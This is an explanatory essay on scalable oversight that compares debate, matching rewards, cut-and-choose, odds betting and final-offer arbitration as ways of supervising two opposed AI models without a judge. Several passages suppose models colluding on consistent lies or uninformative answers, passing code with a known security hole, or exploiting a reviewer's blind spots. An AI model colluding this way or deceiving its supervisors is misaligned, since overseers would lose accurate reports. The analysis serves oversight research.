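# Supervising AI through agreement between opposed models, without a judge

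## Why agreement between two models is not yet evidence of truth

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot check directly. Usually, a person or a second model that imitates people's ratings scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. This works as long as better answers get higher scores. But a person given a proof of several thousand pages or a large body of unfamiliar code may be unable to tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, and training then rewards persuasion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls the result a "dependency trap": people want help from AI where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that judgement to know whether the help is any good.

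One family of proposals uses a second AI system to make up for what the supervisor cannot see. The supervisor puts the same question to two models, gives them opposed interests, and relies on the answer they settle on. Similarly, if a buyer's surveyor and a seller's surveyor arrive at the same valuation, most people take it seriously, because one had a reason to push it down and the other to push it up. But the surveyors may also agree because they used the same out-of-date price list, or because they privately settled on a figure. The procedure's rules determine whether it recovers the truth or only what the two parties have in common.

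### Observable to the parties, unverifiable in court

Economists have studied this problem in contracts. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), give the example of an architect and a builder who put up a building together. Its quality depends on the design, the builder's skill and luck. Both of them know how much each factor contributed. An outsider can inspect the finished building but cannot separate the contributions, so a court could not enforce a contract that rewarded each party for its share. Contract theorists call such facts observable (the parties know them) but not verifiable (a court cannot establish them). Two AI systems are in much the same position when both have found the flaw in a program but the person they work for cannot read the program.

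Economists address this by making payments depend on what the parties themselves report. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that a suitable mechanism lets parties to a contract fill in facts that no court could verify, provided they can commit not to renegotiate afterwards. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what the parties say or do into an outcome and rewards. Economists predict what a mechanism will produce by looking for its equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party gains by changing only its own strategy. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium.

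In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives an example in which an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their preferences depend on which of two states the world is in. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
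| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that Alice and Bob both rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks them for the state, follows their answer if they agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always announces state 2, and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always announces state 1. The authority therefore tosses its coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

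A different game does better, giving the authority the right fuel in both states even though Alice and Bob care nothing for its aims. Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Bob prefers Left whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is Top, so the result is oil. In state 2, Alice prefers Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is Right, so the result is gas.

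The game works because Alice's and Bob's preferences depend on the state, and Maskin proved that some such dependence is necessary. Suppose an outcome is right in state 1 but wrong in state 2, and nobody ranks it lower in state 2 than in state 1. Then any mechanism that delivers it in state 1 also has an equilibrium that delivers it in state 2. This is a problem for AI supervision because a model that pursues reward prefers more reward to less whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". If both models know the answer and their rewards depend only on their reports, their preferences don't change with the truth. Honest reporting may still be an equilibrium, but no set of rules can eliminate all the dishonest ones.

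Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer two readings of what it means for a model to prefer something. The literal reading is that a model's preferences are its training rewards, although they concede that the preferences that emerge from training are often opaque. The looser reading treats "preference" as shorthand for coherent behaviour. Under either reading, a theorem about parties who maximise a stated reward applies to a language model only as far as the model's behaviour follows that reward.

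### AI debate keeps the judge

The best-known proposal for setting models against each other is debate, introduced at OpenAI by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) in *AI safety via debate*. Two models are given a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a short exchange is enough, because a model will avoid false steps that its opponent would expose. In an idealised version, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. A judge who checks single answers without a debate reaches only NP, the problems whose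 solutions are quick to verify. The original argument let the honest side carry out exponentially many steps of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which a far smaller, polynomial number is enough.

This depends on a judge (a person or trusted model that decides which answer is right or which party wins) who can follow the last step. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater claims that the first error in a very long proof is Lemma 23.8, and the other replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge has never seen most of these terms, so the debaters must narrow their dispute to a single inference that the judge can check by its form alone. It is an open question whether people do this reliably. A judge might also understand any three consecutive statements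 in a debate of a hundred and still lose track of the argument, or keep a false belief held from the start. Once the judge is lost, the side that sounds better gets the reward, so both debaters learn to sound better. More capable debaters may make this worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which every oversight game tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

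The models must also be truly opposed. Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, an early post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, imagines an employer who hires one team of very clever people to propose a plan and another to attack it. The attackers may hold back their criticism of a plan they want the employer to adopt, and the proposers, knowing this, may offer such a plan. Christiano proposes making the reward for winning large enough to outweigh any interest the teams have in what the employer decides.

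### Three meanings of "no judge"

If the judge is the weak point, it is natural to look for procedures that don't use one. "No judge" covers three quite different arrangements.

- **Nobody decides.** The rewards depend only on what the models report. The supervisor runs the rules and needs no opinion about the answer. Baliga and Sjöström use the word "judge" for an impartial device that collects messages and orders payments, and they note that it may be a computer program. Such a device belongs to the mechanism and judges nothing in the sense used here.
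- **A judge waits in reserve.** A reserve judge acts only if the parties fail to agree. The judge may rarely hear a case and still influence every settlement, since each party compares the offer in front of it with what it expects to get from a ruling. The judge must be competent on the disputes that would actually come up.
- **A judge checks a random few cases.** Here the parties' agreement does not protect them from inspection. But somebody must be able to find the ground truth (the correct answer, known independently of what the parties report) in whichever cases the draw selects, the hard ones included, even if it takes weeks.

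Random checks and a reserve judge save human time. Only the arrangement in which nobody decides is meant to supervise answers that no human could check, but it also does the least to keep the models truthful.

### Paying two models to match

The simplest mechanism without a judge rewards the models for giving the same answer. Irving and colleagues considered a similar scheme, which would reward both debaters if both are honest. They rejected it because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the debaters could collude on consistent lies.

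Suppose two models answer a yes/no question, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. Each model has private evidence about the right answer, called a signal, which is correct 80% of the time. The two models' errors are independent. The supervisor gives each model a reward of 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise. If both report their signals, they are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they match 68% of the time. If both always answer "yes", they match every time.

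Honesty is an equilibrium of this game. A model whose evidence points to "no" should expect an honest peer to answer "no" with probability 0.68, so switching to "yes" would cut its expected reward from 0.68 to 0.32. But some of the game's other equilibria give higher expected rewards.

| What both models do | How often they match | How often a matched answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Report their evidence | 68% | 94% |
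| Report the opposite of their evidence | 68% | 6% |
| Always answer "yes" | 100% | 50% |
| Answer "yes" if the question has an even number of words | 100% | 50% |

Always answering "yes" is an uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports carry no information about the question. A supervisor would soon notice a long run of "yes". Answering by counting words is harder to spot, because over many questions it can produce a plausible mixture of answers.

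Agreement between honest models is good evidence because it raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 94%. However, the supervisor sees only that the answers match and has to guess which row of the table produced the match. The 94% figure also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If one model's evidence duplicates the other's half the time, the figure drops to about 86%. If it always does, the figure is 80% and the second model adds nothing. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem which precise definition of independence between models such proposals need.

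A milder version of this difficulty arises in contracts between people. Baliga and Sjöström observe that, to keep an architect and a builder honest, it may be necessary to punish both whenever their reports differ. They assume that the two parties know the facts exactly, so honest reports never differ and honest parties are never punished. But two honest AI models with 80% accuracy differ on 32% of questions and lose their reward each time, which gives them a constant reason to look for something easier to agree on than the truth.

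So far the two answers were equally likely. Now suppose "yes" is correct in 90% of cases and both models know it, so they start from the same probabilities, which economists call a common prior. Signals are still correct 80% of the time. A model then receives a "no" signal in 26% of cases, made up of 18 percentage points where the truth is "yes" and 8 where it is "no". A model with a "no" signal should therefore still think "yes" is 69% likely to be true. It should expect an honest peer to answer "yes" with probability 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2, or about 0.62. Answering "yes" against its own signal therefore earns 0.62 on average, while answering "no" earns 0.38, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. In this game, that happens whenever the prior probability of the more common answer exceeds the accuracy of the signals, here 80%.

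Although "yes" is the model's best guess anyway, the supervisor loses the chance to combine the two models' evidence. Both signals point to "no" in 10% of cases, and "no" is the right answer in 64% of those, which neither model could have concluded alone. If the question is whether a piece of mostly sound code is safe to run, these are the cases where anyone would want a second opinion, and a reward for matching hides them.

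Adding a reserve judge to this game would not help, because two models that always answer "yes" never disagree, so the judge never hears a case. The rewards have to make it worthwhile for a model to break a false agreement, or make the false agreement worthless. Economics, law and cryptography suggest four ways to do this. The first is to let one party's choice check the other's offer, as when one child cuts the cake and the other picks a slice. The second is to keep a judge in reserve and give the party with the better case a reason to go to the judge. The third is to make opposed biases cancel by tying each model's reward to the other's action. Bergemann and colleagues show that this can bring the outcome close to the designer's ideal, if the designer knows enough about the form the biases take. The fourth is to score reports by how surprising their agreement is, so that a match on an answer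 everybody expected earns little or nothing. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea to language models by measuring how much one model's answer helps a separate model predict another's.

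## Cut-and-choose: one side divides, the other picks

Two children can share a cake without an adult's help if one cuts it and the other picks a piece first. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ann, who cuts, likes chocolate three times as much as vanilla, so the chocolate half is worth 75 points to her and the vanilla half 25. She doesn't know what Ben likes. If she cuts between the flavours, Ben may take the chocolate and leave her with 25 points. If she cuts off two thirds of the chocolate, which is a third of the whole cake, each piece is worth 50 points to her, so she gets 50 whichever piece Ben picks. Ben, who likes both flavours equally, takes the larger piece, worth 67 points to him.

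Cut-and-choose is the best case for relying on rivalry alone. Ann doesn't care about being fair, and Ben doesn't have to trust her, know her tastes or weigh the pieces. If she makes one piece better than the other, he can take it. An adult only has to make sure that Ben picks first.

An observer can also learn from Ann's cut where she is indifferent between the two pieces, but can learn nothing from it beyond how she values them. If both children believe the blue icing tastes of blueberries when it is only dyed blue, they can divide the cake to their satisfaction and still be wrong about the icing.

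The cut reveals Ann's valuation only because she doesn't know Ben's. If she knows that he cares only about size, she can cut a piece that is all chocolate and slightly less than half the cake. Ben takes the other piece, and Ann keeps one worth almost 75 points to her. The cut now shows where Ben is indifferent. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) proves that a rule can rarely prevent this. A rule is strategy-proof if each party does best by being honest whatever the other does, which is a stronger requirement than incentive compatibility. If the parties' possible tastes have only two different halfway points between them, a form of divide-and-choose is strategy-proof, wastes nothing and leaves neither party preferring the other's piece. With three or more possible halfway points, no rule has all three properties.

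When the game is repeated, the cutter can learn the chooser's tastes. This matters for AI models, which would play such a game many times in training. In an algorithm from *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (2024), the cutter tries each of five cut points repeatedly, notes which side the chooser usually picks at each, and then continues the search in a narrower stretch of cake. The algorithm has to allow for a chooser who picks the worse piece for a while to mislead the cutter.

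### From cake to AI alignment

*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses cake-cutting to argue that well-chosen rules can align AI systems with what people want. In the example, two AI agents have learned in training to get as much cake as possible, while the user wants equal shares. Without a rule, whichever agent cuts the cake takes all of it. If the cutter has to choose second, the agents produce equal shares by pursuing their own aims, so nobody has to change the agents' goals. Zhang and colleagues propose searching automatically for rules that do the same for other human goals.

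The example works because both agents care only about the amount of cake. They value the two pieces equally when the cut is in the middle, so the user knows the right cut in advance and can check whether the agents made it. The rule enforces an answer the user already knows rather than finding a new one. If the cutter had Ann's tastes, it would divide the cake into one third and two thirds.

Zhang and colleagues also appeal to the revelation principle, a theorem that any outcome a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved in an equilibrium where everyone reports honestly. They therefore call incentive compatibility a "free lunch". But the theorem does not rule out other equilibria, such as one in which two models rewarded for giving matching answers always answer "yes".

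For cut-and-choose to say anything about a question of fact, the parties must divide something whose value to them depends on that fact.

### Swapping estates and naming a price

Classical Athens applied the idea to wealth. The city made rich citizens pay for public services such as warships, and a man with this duty could challenge someone he thought richer to take it over. Under this procedure, called antidosis, the other man could accept the duty, exchange estates with the challenger or let a jury decide. Suppose the challenger owns 10 talents of silver and the duty costs 1. A rival who owns 15 would rather pay 1 than swap 15 for 10. A rival who owns 6 would swap, and the challenger would lose 4 talents and still have to pay for the service. It therefore made sense to challenge only a richer man, and the city did not have to value either estate. However, a jury still had to decide if the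 other man refused both options, and the procedure's results were not certain. *The Athenian Trierarchy* (Kaiser, 2007) models the wider system of public duties as a game in which citizens have private information, and finds several equilibria, in which citizens may or may not volunteer.

Business partners use a closer relative of the cake rule. Under a buy-sell clause, one partner names a price for half the company, and the other must either buy the first partner's half or sell their own at that price. *Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) gives the example of a company worth $500 million to whichever partner ends up owning it. A price of $250 million leaves each partner with $250 million. If the first partner names $225 million, the other buys, and if the first names $275 million, the other sells. Either way, the first partner ends up with $225 million and the other with $275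 million. The American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the possibility of having to buy or sell "keeps the first mover honest". Unlike Ann's cut, the price reveals to an outsider something both partners know.

This changes when only one partner knows what the company is worth. Suppose it is worth $250 million with probability 75% and $500 million with probability 25%. An uninformed partner who names $125 million gets $125 million in either case. Naming $250 million would bring $250 million if the company is worth $500 million and nothing if it is worth $250 million, or $62.5 million on average. The uninformed partner therefore always names $125 million, so no one can learn the company's value from the price. If the company is worth $500 million, the informed partner buys and is left with $375 million.

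Cut-and-choose works better if the informed partner names the price. In one equilibrium, this partner names half the company's true value, and the uninformed partner buys at the low price and sells at the high one. Naming the low price for a valuable company would then mean selling half of it for $125 million instead of $250 million. But a chooser who trusts the price is indifferent between buying and selling, and may as well toss a coin. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) shows that the informed partner's average payoff then doesn't depend on the price. If the company is worth V and the price is p, that partner receives p half the time and V − p half the time, which averages V/2. Honest pricing is still an equilibrium, but so is naming the same average price for every company, which is uninformative.

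Landeo and Spier tested the clause on 62 students, who played for money. Each unit in the game stood for a million in the example, and the students could choose among six prices from 105 to 270.

| Who named the price | Company's value | Most common price | Average price | Equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed partner | 250 | 125 | 144 | 60% |
| Informed partner | 500 | 250 | 214 | 40% |
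| Uninformed partner | 250 | 125 | 137 | 82% |
| Uninformed partner | 500 | 125 | 140 | 7% |

Informed partners disclosed much of what they knew through their average price, which rose by 70 when the value of half the company rose by 125. They had good reason not to lie, since the uninformed choosers bought 90% of the time at a price of 125 and sold 97% of the time at 250. Still, most of the valuable companies were not split equally, even when an informed partner named the price.

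Partners often avoid naming a price. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of 33 real-estate investment trusts, all of which had such clauses in their agreements, although 82% rarely or never used them. One reason is that a partner can hope to gain more from a simple offer to buy or sell. Another is that choosing can be the better role. *The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022), which studies partners who value the company differently, finds that each prefers to choose if the other's valuation is only slightly uncertain. In a further experiment, described in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (2013), Landeo and Spier let the partners decide whether to name a price. In 24% of rounds neither did, and the company stayed deadlocked. When somebody did, only 10% of the splits were equal, compared with 28% when the informed partner had to name the price.

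A supervisor of AI models could avoid the deadlock by making the game compulsory. But to have the better-informed model name the price, the supervisor has to know which model that is.

### Naming the odds on a statement

The buy-sell clause can be adapted to supervise answers by replacing the company with a bet. The bet is a ticket that pays 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. Model A names a probability p that the statement is true, and Model B then chooses whether to buy a ticket from A or sell one to A at price p.

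Suppose both models know that the true probability is q, so the ticket is worth q on average. B buys if p is below q and sells if p is above q, gaining |q − p| on average in either case. A loses the same amount, so A's best offer is p = q. For example, if the statement is 70% likely and A says 50%, B buys and gains 0.2 on average.

This game improves on paying the models to match because B gains by breaking a false agreement. If A always names 100%, B sells every time and profits from every statement that turns out to be false. The game also meets Maskin's condition that preferences depend on the state of the world, because B wants to buy when the true odds are above A's price and sell when they are below it.

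#### What happens if B knows less

Suppose a statement's probability is either 20% or 80%. A knows which, but B knows only that the two are equally likely. If B ignores what A's price might reveal, B buys below 50% and sells above it. A can then name 49% when the probability is 20% and 51% when it is 80%, and gain 0.29 on average in either case. The supervisor sees prices near 50% for statements whose probability is actually 20% or 80%.

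B can protect itself by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. If A overprices the ticket, A's loss when B sells cancels its gain when B buys. A's expected gain is therefore zero at any price, so A has no reason to prefer an honest one. This is another form of Brooks and colleagues' result that both naming the true odds and naming 50% every time are equilibria.

If B knows the odds and A doesn't, only B's choice is informative. If A sets the price at 50% and B buys, the supervisor can infer that the probability is above 50%. The supervisor could repeat the question at other prices to close in on B's estimate, much as a cutter can search for a chooser's halfway point. But B might then choose against its own estimate in early rounds to get better prices later.

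Partial knowledge on both sides creates a different distortion. The two models from the matching game face two equally likely answers, and each has independent evidence that is correct 80% of the time. If A's evidence points to "yes", A believes "yes" with 80% confidence. If B infers this from a high price and adds its own evidence, B reaches 94% confidence in "yes" when its evidence agrees (probability 0.68) and 50% otherwise, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out.

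At a price of 80%, B gains 0.14 by buying when its evidence agrees with A's and 0.30 by selling when it doesn't, so A loses 0.19 on average. At a price of 94%, A loses nothing when B's evidence agrees and 0.44 when it doesn't, which averages 0.14. A therefore does better to name 94% even though it believes 80%, and a supervisor who took 94% as the probability would be overconfident. If B buys when it is indifferent, the supervisor could still recover both models' evidence from the price and B's choice together, because the probability is 94% when B buys and 50% when B sells.

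Landeo and Spier report a related finding by the economist John Morgan that buy-sell clauses favour the chooser when each partner has private evidence about a common value. An arbitrator can make the game fair by tossing a coin to decide who buys. But in the odds game, a coin toss would also remove A's reason to name honest odds.

#### Who settles the bet

The incentives work only if someone finds out whether the statement is true. Otherwise the ticket never pays, and A has no reason to set the true odds rather than any others.

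If a person's verdict settles the bet, the ticket is worth the probability that this person will say "true". Suppose both models know that a program contains a hidden security hole, and that a human reviewer would still pass it 90% of the time. A's best price for "this program is safe" is then 90%. B has no profitable reply, so the models agree on 90% for a statement they both know is false.

Where the ground truth becomes known, a supervisor may not need the second model to make the first one report honestly. Forecasters have long used a quadratic penalty, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if false. The expected penalty is smallest when p equals the forecaster's own belief, so a single model that is 80% confident should say 80%. B adds a second source of evidence, and its choice can be an early sign that something is wrong, before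 the truth is known.

This makes the odds game most useful for questions that a test or later events will answer, such as whether a program will crash under a given load. If people can never establish the answer, they have no ground truth for scoring the game.

### Cut-and-choose in cryptography

Cryptographers use the same name for a different procedure. The entry *Cut-and-choose protocol* in the Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security describes it as a way for one party to convince another that it constructed some data honestly by an agreed method, with a small chance that a fault goes undetected. Zhu, Huang and colleagues explain the basic idea in *The Cut-and-Choose Game and its Application to Cryptographic Protocols*. One party constructs n versions of a message, and the other checks some at random and uses the rest.

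Cut-and-choose is commonly used with garbled circuits, which are encrypted versions of a computation that let two parties combine private data without showing it to each other. The receiver of a circuit can't tell from its encrypted form whether it performs the agreed computation. As *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* explains, the sender therefore sends many circuits, and the receiver picks some to open and check. The sender has to commit to all the circuits before the receiver picks, for instance by sending a digital fingerprint of each, so that it can't replace a bad one afterwards.

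Suppose the sender prepares n copies, one of them bad, and the receiver opens all but one. The receiver misses the bad copy only if it is the one left closed, which happens with probability 1/n. That is 10% for ten copies and 1% for a hundred. A second bad copy would not help the sender, because the receiver would always open at least one of the two.

More elaborate versions leave several copies closed and make undetected cheating much less likely. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of secure computation, 40 circuits are enough to reduce the chance of undetected cheating to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. In a protocol where one good circuit among the closed ones is enough to defeat the cheat, the sender has to guess exactly which circuits the receiver will open. If the receiver tosses a coin to decide whether to open each circuit, the sender has to guess all 40 tosses correctly.

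All these figures assume that the receiver recognises a bad copy when they open it. With garbled circuits this check is mechanical. The sender reveals the random numbers used to build the circuit, and the receiver rebuilds it and compares the two. But suppose a model writes 100 proofs, one of them wrong. A reviewer opens 99 and overlooks a fault half the time. The wrong proof then goes undetected with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 50%. Asking for more proofs can't bring this below 50%, because the reviewer would still miss half the faults.

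Zhu and colleagues point out that checking a copy and using it may take very different amounts of work, yet most protocols fix the number of checks in advance without accounting for this. The difference can be enormous for AI answers, since a mathematician may need weeks to check a proof that someone else can apply in a minute. A supervisor also has less reason to leave AI answers unchecked. Opening a garbled circuit reveals the secrets that protect the private data, so nobody can safely use it afterwards, whereas a proof is as useful after inspection as before. A supervisor with a quick and reliable check would apply it to every answer. If checking took too much work, the supervisor would check only a sample and rely on the risk of a random audit to deter cheating on the rest.

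## Final-offer arbitration: the threat of a judge makes the parties settle

Arbitration relies on a judge held in reserve instead of random audits. If the parties can't agree, an arbitrator decides. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any figure they think is right.

In 1966 the labour-relations scholar Carl Stevens argued that this discourages agreement, because arbitrators often seem to split the difference. Suppose a union asks for $40 an hour and the employer offers $30. If the arbitrator will pick the midpoint, the union can raise it from $35 to $45 by asking for $60. The employer has the same reason to offer less, and neither side wants to concede anything before the hearing. Economists call this the chilling effect.

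Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration, which forbids the arbitrator to compromise. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two unchanged. A union that asks for $60 now risks getting the employer's $30. Advocates expected both sides to moderate their offers until they were close, and then to settle rather than risk losing outright.

Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for players' salaries since the 1970s. Several American states adopted it for public employees' pay, according to *Alternative dispute resolution* (Dickinson, 2014). More recently, it has been used for disputes over medical bills from outside a patient's insurance network. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) dates this use to 2022 at the federal level.

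Final-offer arbitration is attractive for AI supervision because the judge is rarely needed and, when needed, only has to decide which of two answers is closer to the truth.

### Where the offers end up

Economists worked out the theory only after legislators had begun to adopt the procedure. *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) and *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) found that the two parties' offers do not converge.

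To see why, suppose two AI models estimate the number of hidden faults in a large program. One model earns more reward when the final figure is lower, and the other when it is higher. If they can't agree, a human reviewer estimates the number and picks the offer closer to that estimate. The models can't predict the reviewer's estimate exactly, but they assign it the same probability distribution, with median m and density f.

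The low offer is a, the high offer is b and their midpoint is y. The low offer wins if the reviewer's view falls below y, which happens with probability F(y). The expected outcome is therefore a × F(y) + b × (1 − F(y)).

If the high side raises b slightly, it collects the increase only when it wins, so this raises its expected outcome at the rate 1 − F(y). But the midpoint rises by half as much as the offer, which makes winning less likely. Losing instead of winning lowers the outcome by b − a, so this reduces the expected outcome at the rate (b − a) × f(y)/2. At the high side's best offer, these two rates are equal. The same reasoning for the low side gives F(y) = (b − a) × f(y)/2. Both conditions hold only if F(y) is one half, so the midpoint is the median m and the offers are 1/f(m) apart.

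For a normal distribution, this gap is about 2.5 standard deviations. If the reviewer's view centres on 40 with a standard deviation of 10, the offers are about 27.5 and 52.5. If the high side asked for one more fault, it would gain 1 in the half of cases it wins, or 0.5 on average. But its chance of winning would fall by two percentage points, and because winning gives it 25 more than losing, it would also lose 0.5 on average, cancelling the gain.

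Stevens was right that the rule restrains extreme offers. *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (Gibbons, 1988) points out that an arbitrator who always split the difference would receive the most extreme offers possible. But the derivation doesn't use the true number of faults. If both models know that the program has 70 faults, they still offer 27.5 and 52.5. If the high side honestly offered 70 against 27.5, it would win only 19% of the time, and the average outcome would fall from 40 to 35.6. If the models find the reviewer harder to predict, with a standard deviation of 20, they offer 15 and 65.

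The economist Vincent Crawford made a similar criticism in 1979. *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos, 2005) quotes him as saying that the parties "reveal their perceptions of the arbitrator" rather than their own preferences. That may be acceptable in a pay dispute, where the right wage depends partly on what a reasonable outsider would think fair, but the number of faults in a program doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

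#### Changing the rules

Brams and Merrill later designed combined arbitration to close the gap between the offers. If the arbitrator's view lies between the two offers, the nearer one wins as before. If it lies outside them, the arbitrator imposes that view. A party no longer needs an ambitious offer to benefit from an unusually favourable arbitrator, and *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* proves that both offers converge on the median if the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. In the example, both models would offer 40, so they would agree but still be wrong by 30.

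Most AI answers contain several claims, so a supervisor would also have to decide whether the reviewer chooses between whole answers or judges each claim separately. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) models a dispute over two quantities and argues that, when the arbitrator chooses between whole packages, each side does best to make all its offers reasonable to the arbitrator. Critics of this method worry that a party will instead slip an outrageous demand in among reasonable ones.

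### A judge who learns from the offers

So far we have assumed that the arbitrator ignores what the offers might reveal. Gibbons drops this assumption. In his model, the parties know their situation better than the arbitrator, who starts from public facts and also investigates independently.

Suppose similar programs have 40 faults on average, with a standard deviation of about 20. The reviewer also runs tests, which give an estimate that is right on average and has the same standard deviation. Past programs and tests are therefore equally reliable, so a reviewer who ignores the offers averages 40 and the test estimate. If the program has 70 faults, the models know this and expect the reviewer's average to centre on 55, so they offer about 42.5 and 67.5.

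A reviewer who understands the models' reasoning can infer from offers centred on 55 that the models expect the tests to point to 70. Gibbons uses this argument to prove that in every equilibrium, the arbitrator learns something from the offers.

In one equilibrium, the offers reveal everything the parties know. In the example, the models offer about 45 and 95. The reviewer infers from the midpoint that the program has 70 faults, then uses the tests as a tie-breaker, picking the high offer if the tests came out above 70 and the low one otherwise. A model could try to mislead the reviewer with a more extreme offer, but that offer would be more likely to lose.

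The offers stay 50 apart even though the reviewer has learned the exact number, but the models can get the same average outcome by settling at 70. The strongest argument for keeping a judge in reserve is therefore that the threat of review can produce the right answer before anyone runs a test, even when the reviewer would have been wrong without the models' help.

It requires both models to have the same information, but Gibbons concedes that real parties probably have different beliefs. It also requires the reviewer to have independent evidence. If the tests had a standard deviation of 40, the offers would be 100 apart. The gap grows without limit as the tests become less informative.

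Above all, the tests must be right on average. Suppose they regularly miss one kind of fault, so their results centre on 40 when the true number is 70, and the models know this but the reviewer doesn't. The offers then centre on 40, and the reviewer concludes that 40 is correct. Learning from the offers can correct a reviewer's outdated assumptions about programs in general, but not a systematic mistake in the reviewer's own investigation.

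Gibbons also describes a harsher scheme. The arbitrator asks each party what it knows and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, the arbitrator compares both answers with the investigation, and the party whose answer is less plausible must pay the other a large sum. Suppose both models say 60 when the truth is 70. A model that switches to 70 wins if the tests come out above 65, which happens 60% of the time. With a payment of 100, switching gains it about 20 on average, which is more than the 10 that even the side that wants a low figure could lose from a higher one.

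Gibbons shows that a large enough payment makes honesty the only equilibrium if the investigation is correlated with what the parties know. Maskin's theorem rules this out when rewards depend only on reports, but here the investigation ties the rewards to the truth. The arbitrator must commit to the scheme in advance, which is easier for a supervisor who programs the rewards than for a labour arbitrator. The investigation can be imperfect, but its results must still tend towards the truth. If the tests centred on 40 when the true value was different, the payment would move both models' reports towards 40.

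### Why the parties would settle

The threat of a hearing gives risk-neutral parties no reason to settle. In the first example, offers of 27.5 and 52.5 win equally often, so both models expect an average of 40 from a hearing. Settling at 40 is only as good for them as a hearing, and one of them would prefer a hearing to any other figure.

Bolton and Katok (1998) explain in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* that risk aversion creates room for a deal. A risk-averse party accepts a somewhat worse figure to avoid the gamble of a hearing. Suppose the high side would take 36 for certain and the low side would accept anything up to 41. Both then prefer any figure between 36 and 41 to a hearing. The middle of this range is 38.5 rather than 40, because the high side dislikes the gamble more. The number of faults they settle on therefore depends partly on which model is more cautious.

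Farber finds that greater uncertainty about the arbitrator widens this range. But it also drives the final offers apart, so the ruling is more extreme if talks fail. The more risk-averse side submits a more moderate offer and so wins more often.

This may help explain a pattern in New Jersey, where police unions and public employers had to take unresolved pay disputes to arbitration. Unions won a high proportion of final-offer cases, yet Ashenfelter and Bloom, in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, conclude that the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards as in conventional arbitration. Similarly, a supervisor who saw one AI model win most of its hearings could not infer that it was more truthful, because it might have won by making more cautious offers.

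Optimism makes settlement harder. If the high side expects the reviewer's view to centre on 45 and the low side expects 35, each thinks a hearing will favour it. Both would have to be quite averse to risk to agree on any figure. Dickinson's review concludes that optimism is a more serious obstacle to agreement than bargainers' attitudes to risk.

### What happened in experiments

*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) reports the best-known test of whether final offers encourage settlement. *Bargaining Efficiency and Screening* (Charness, 1998) describes the set-up. Pairs of people bargained over a number between 100 and 500. One person earned more if the number was higher, and the other earned more if it was lower. They could communicate only by making or accepting offers, and had 330 seconds to agree. If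 they failed, a random draw with a mean of 350 served as the arbitrator's view. The participants saw a list of past decisions and knew that their bargaining could not influence the next decision.

Final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues report a difference of 10 percentage points in the closest comparison. Disputes were far less common when no arbitrator was available and both sides lost everything if they failed to agree.

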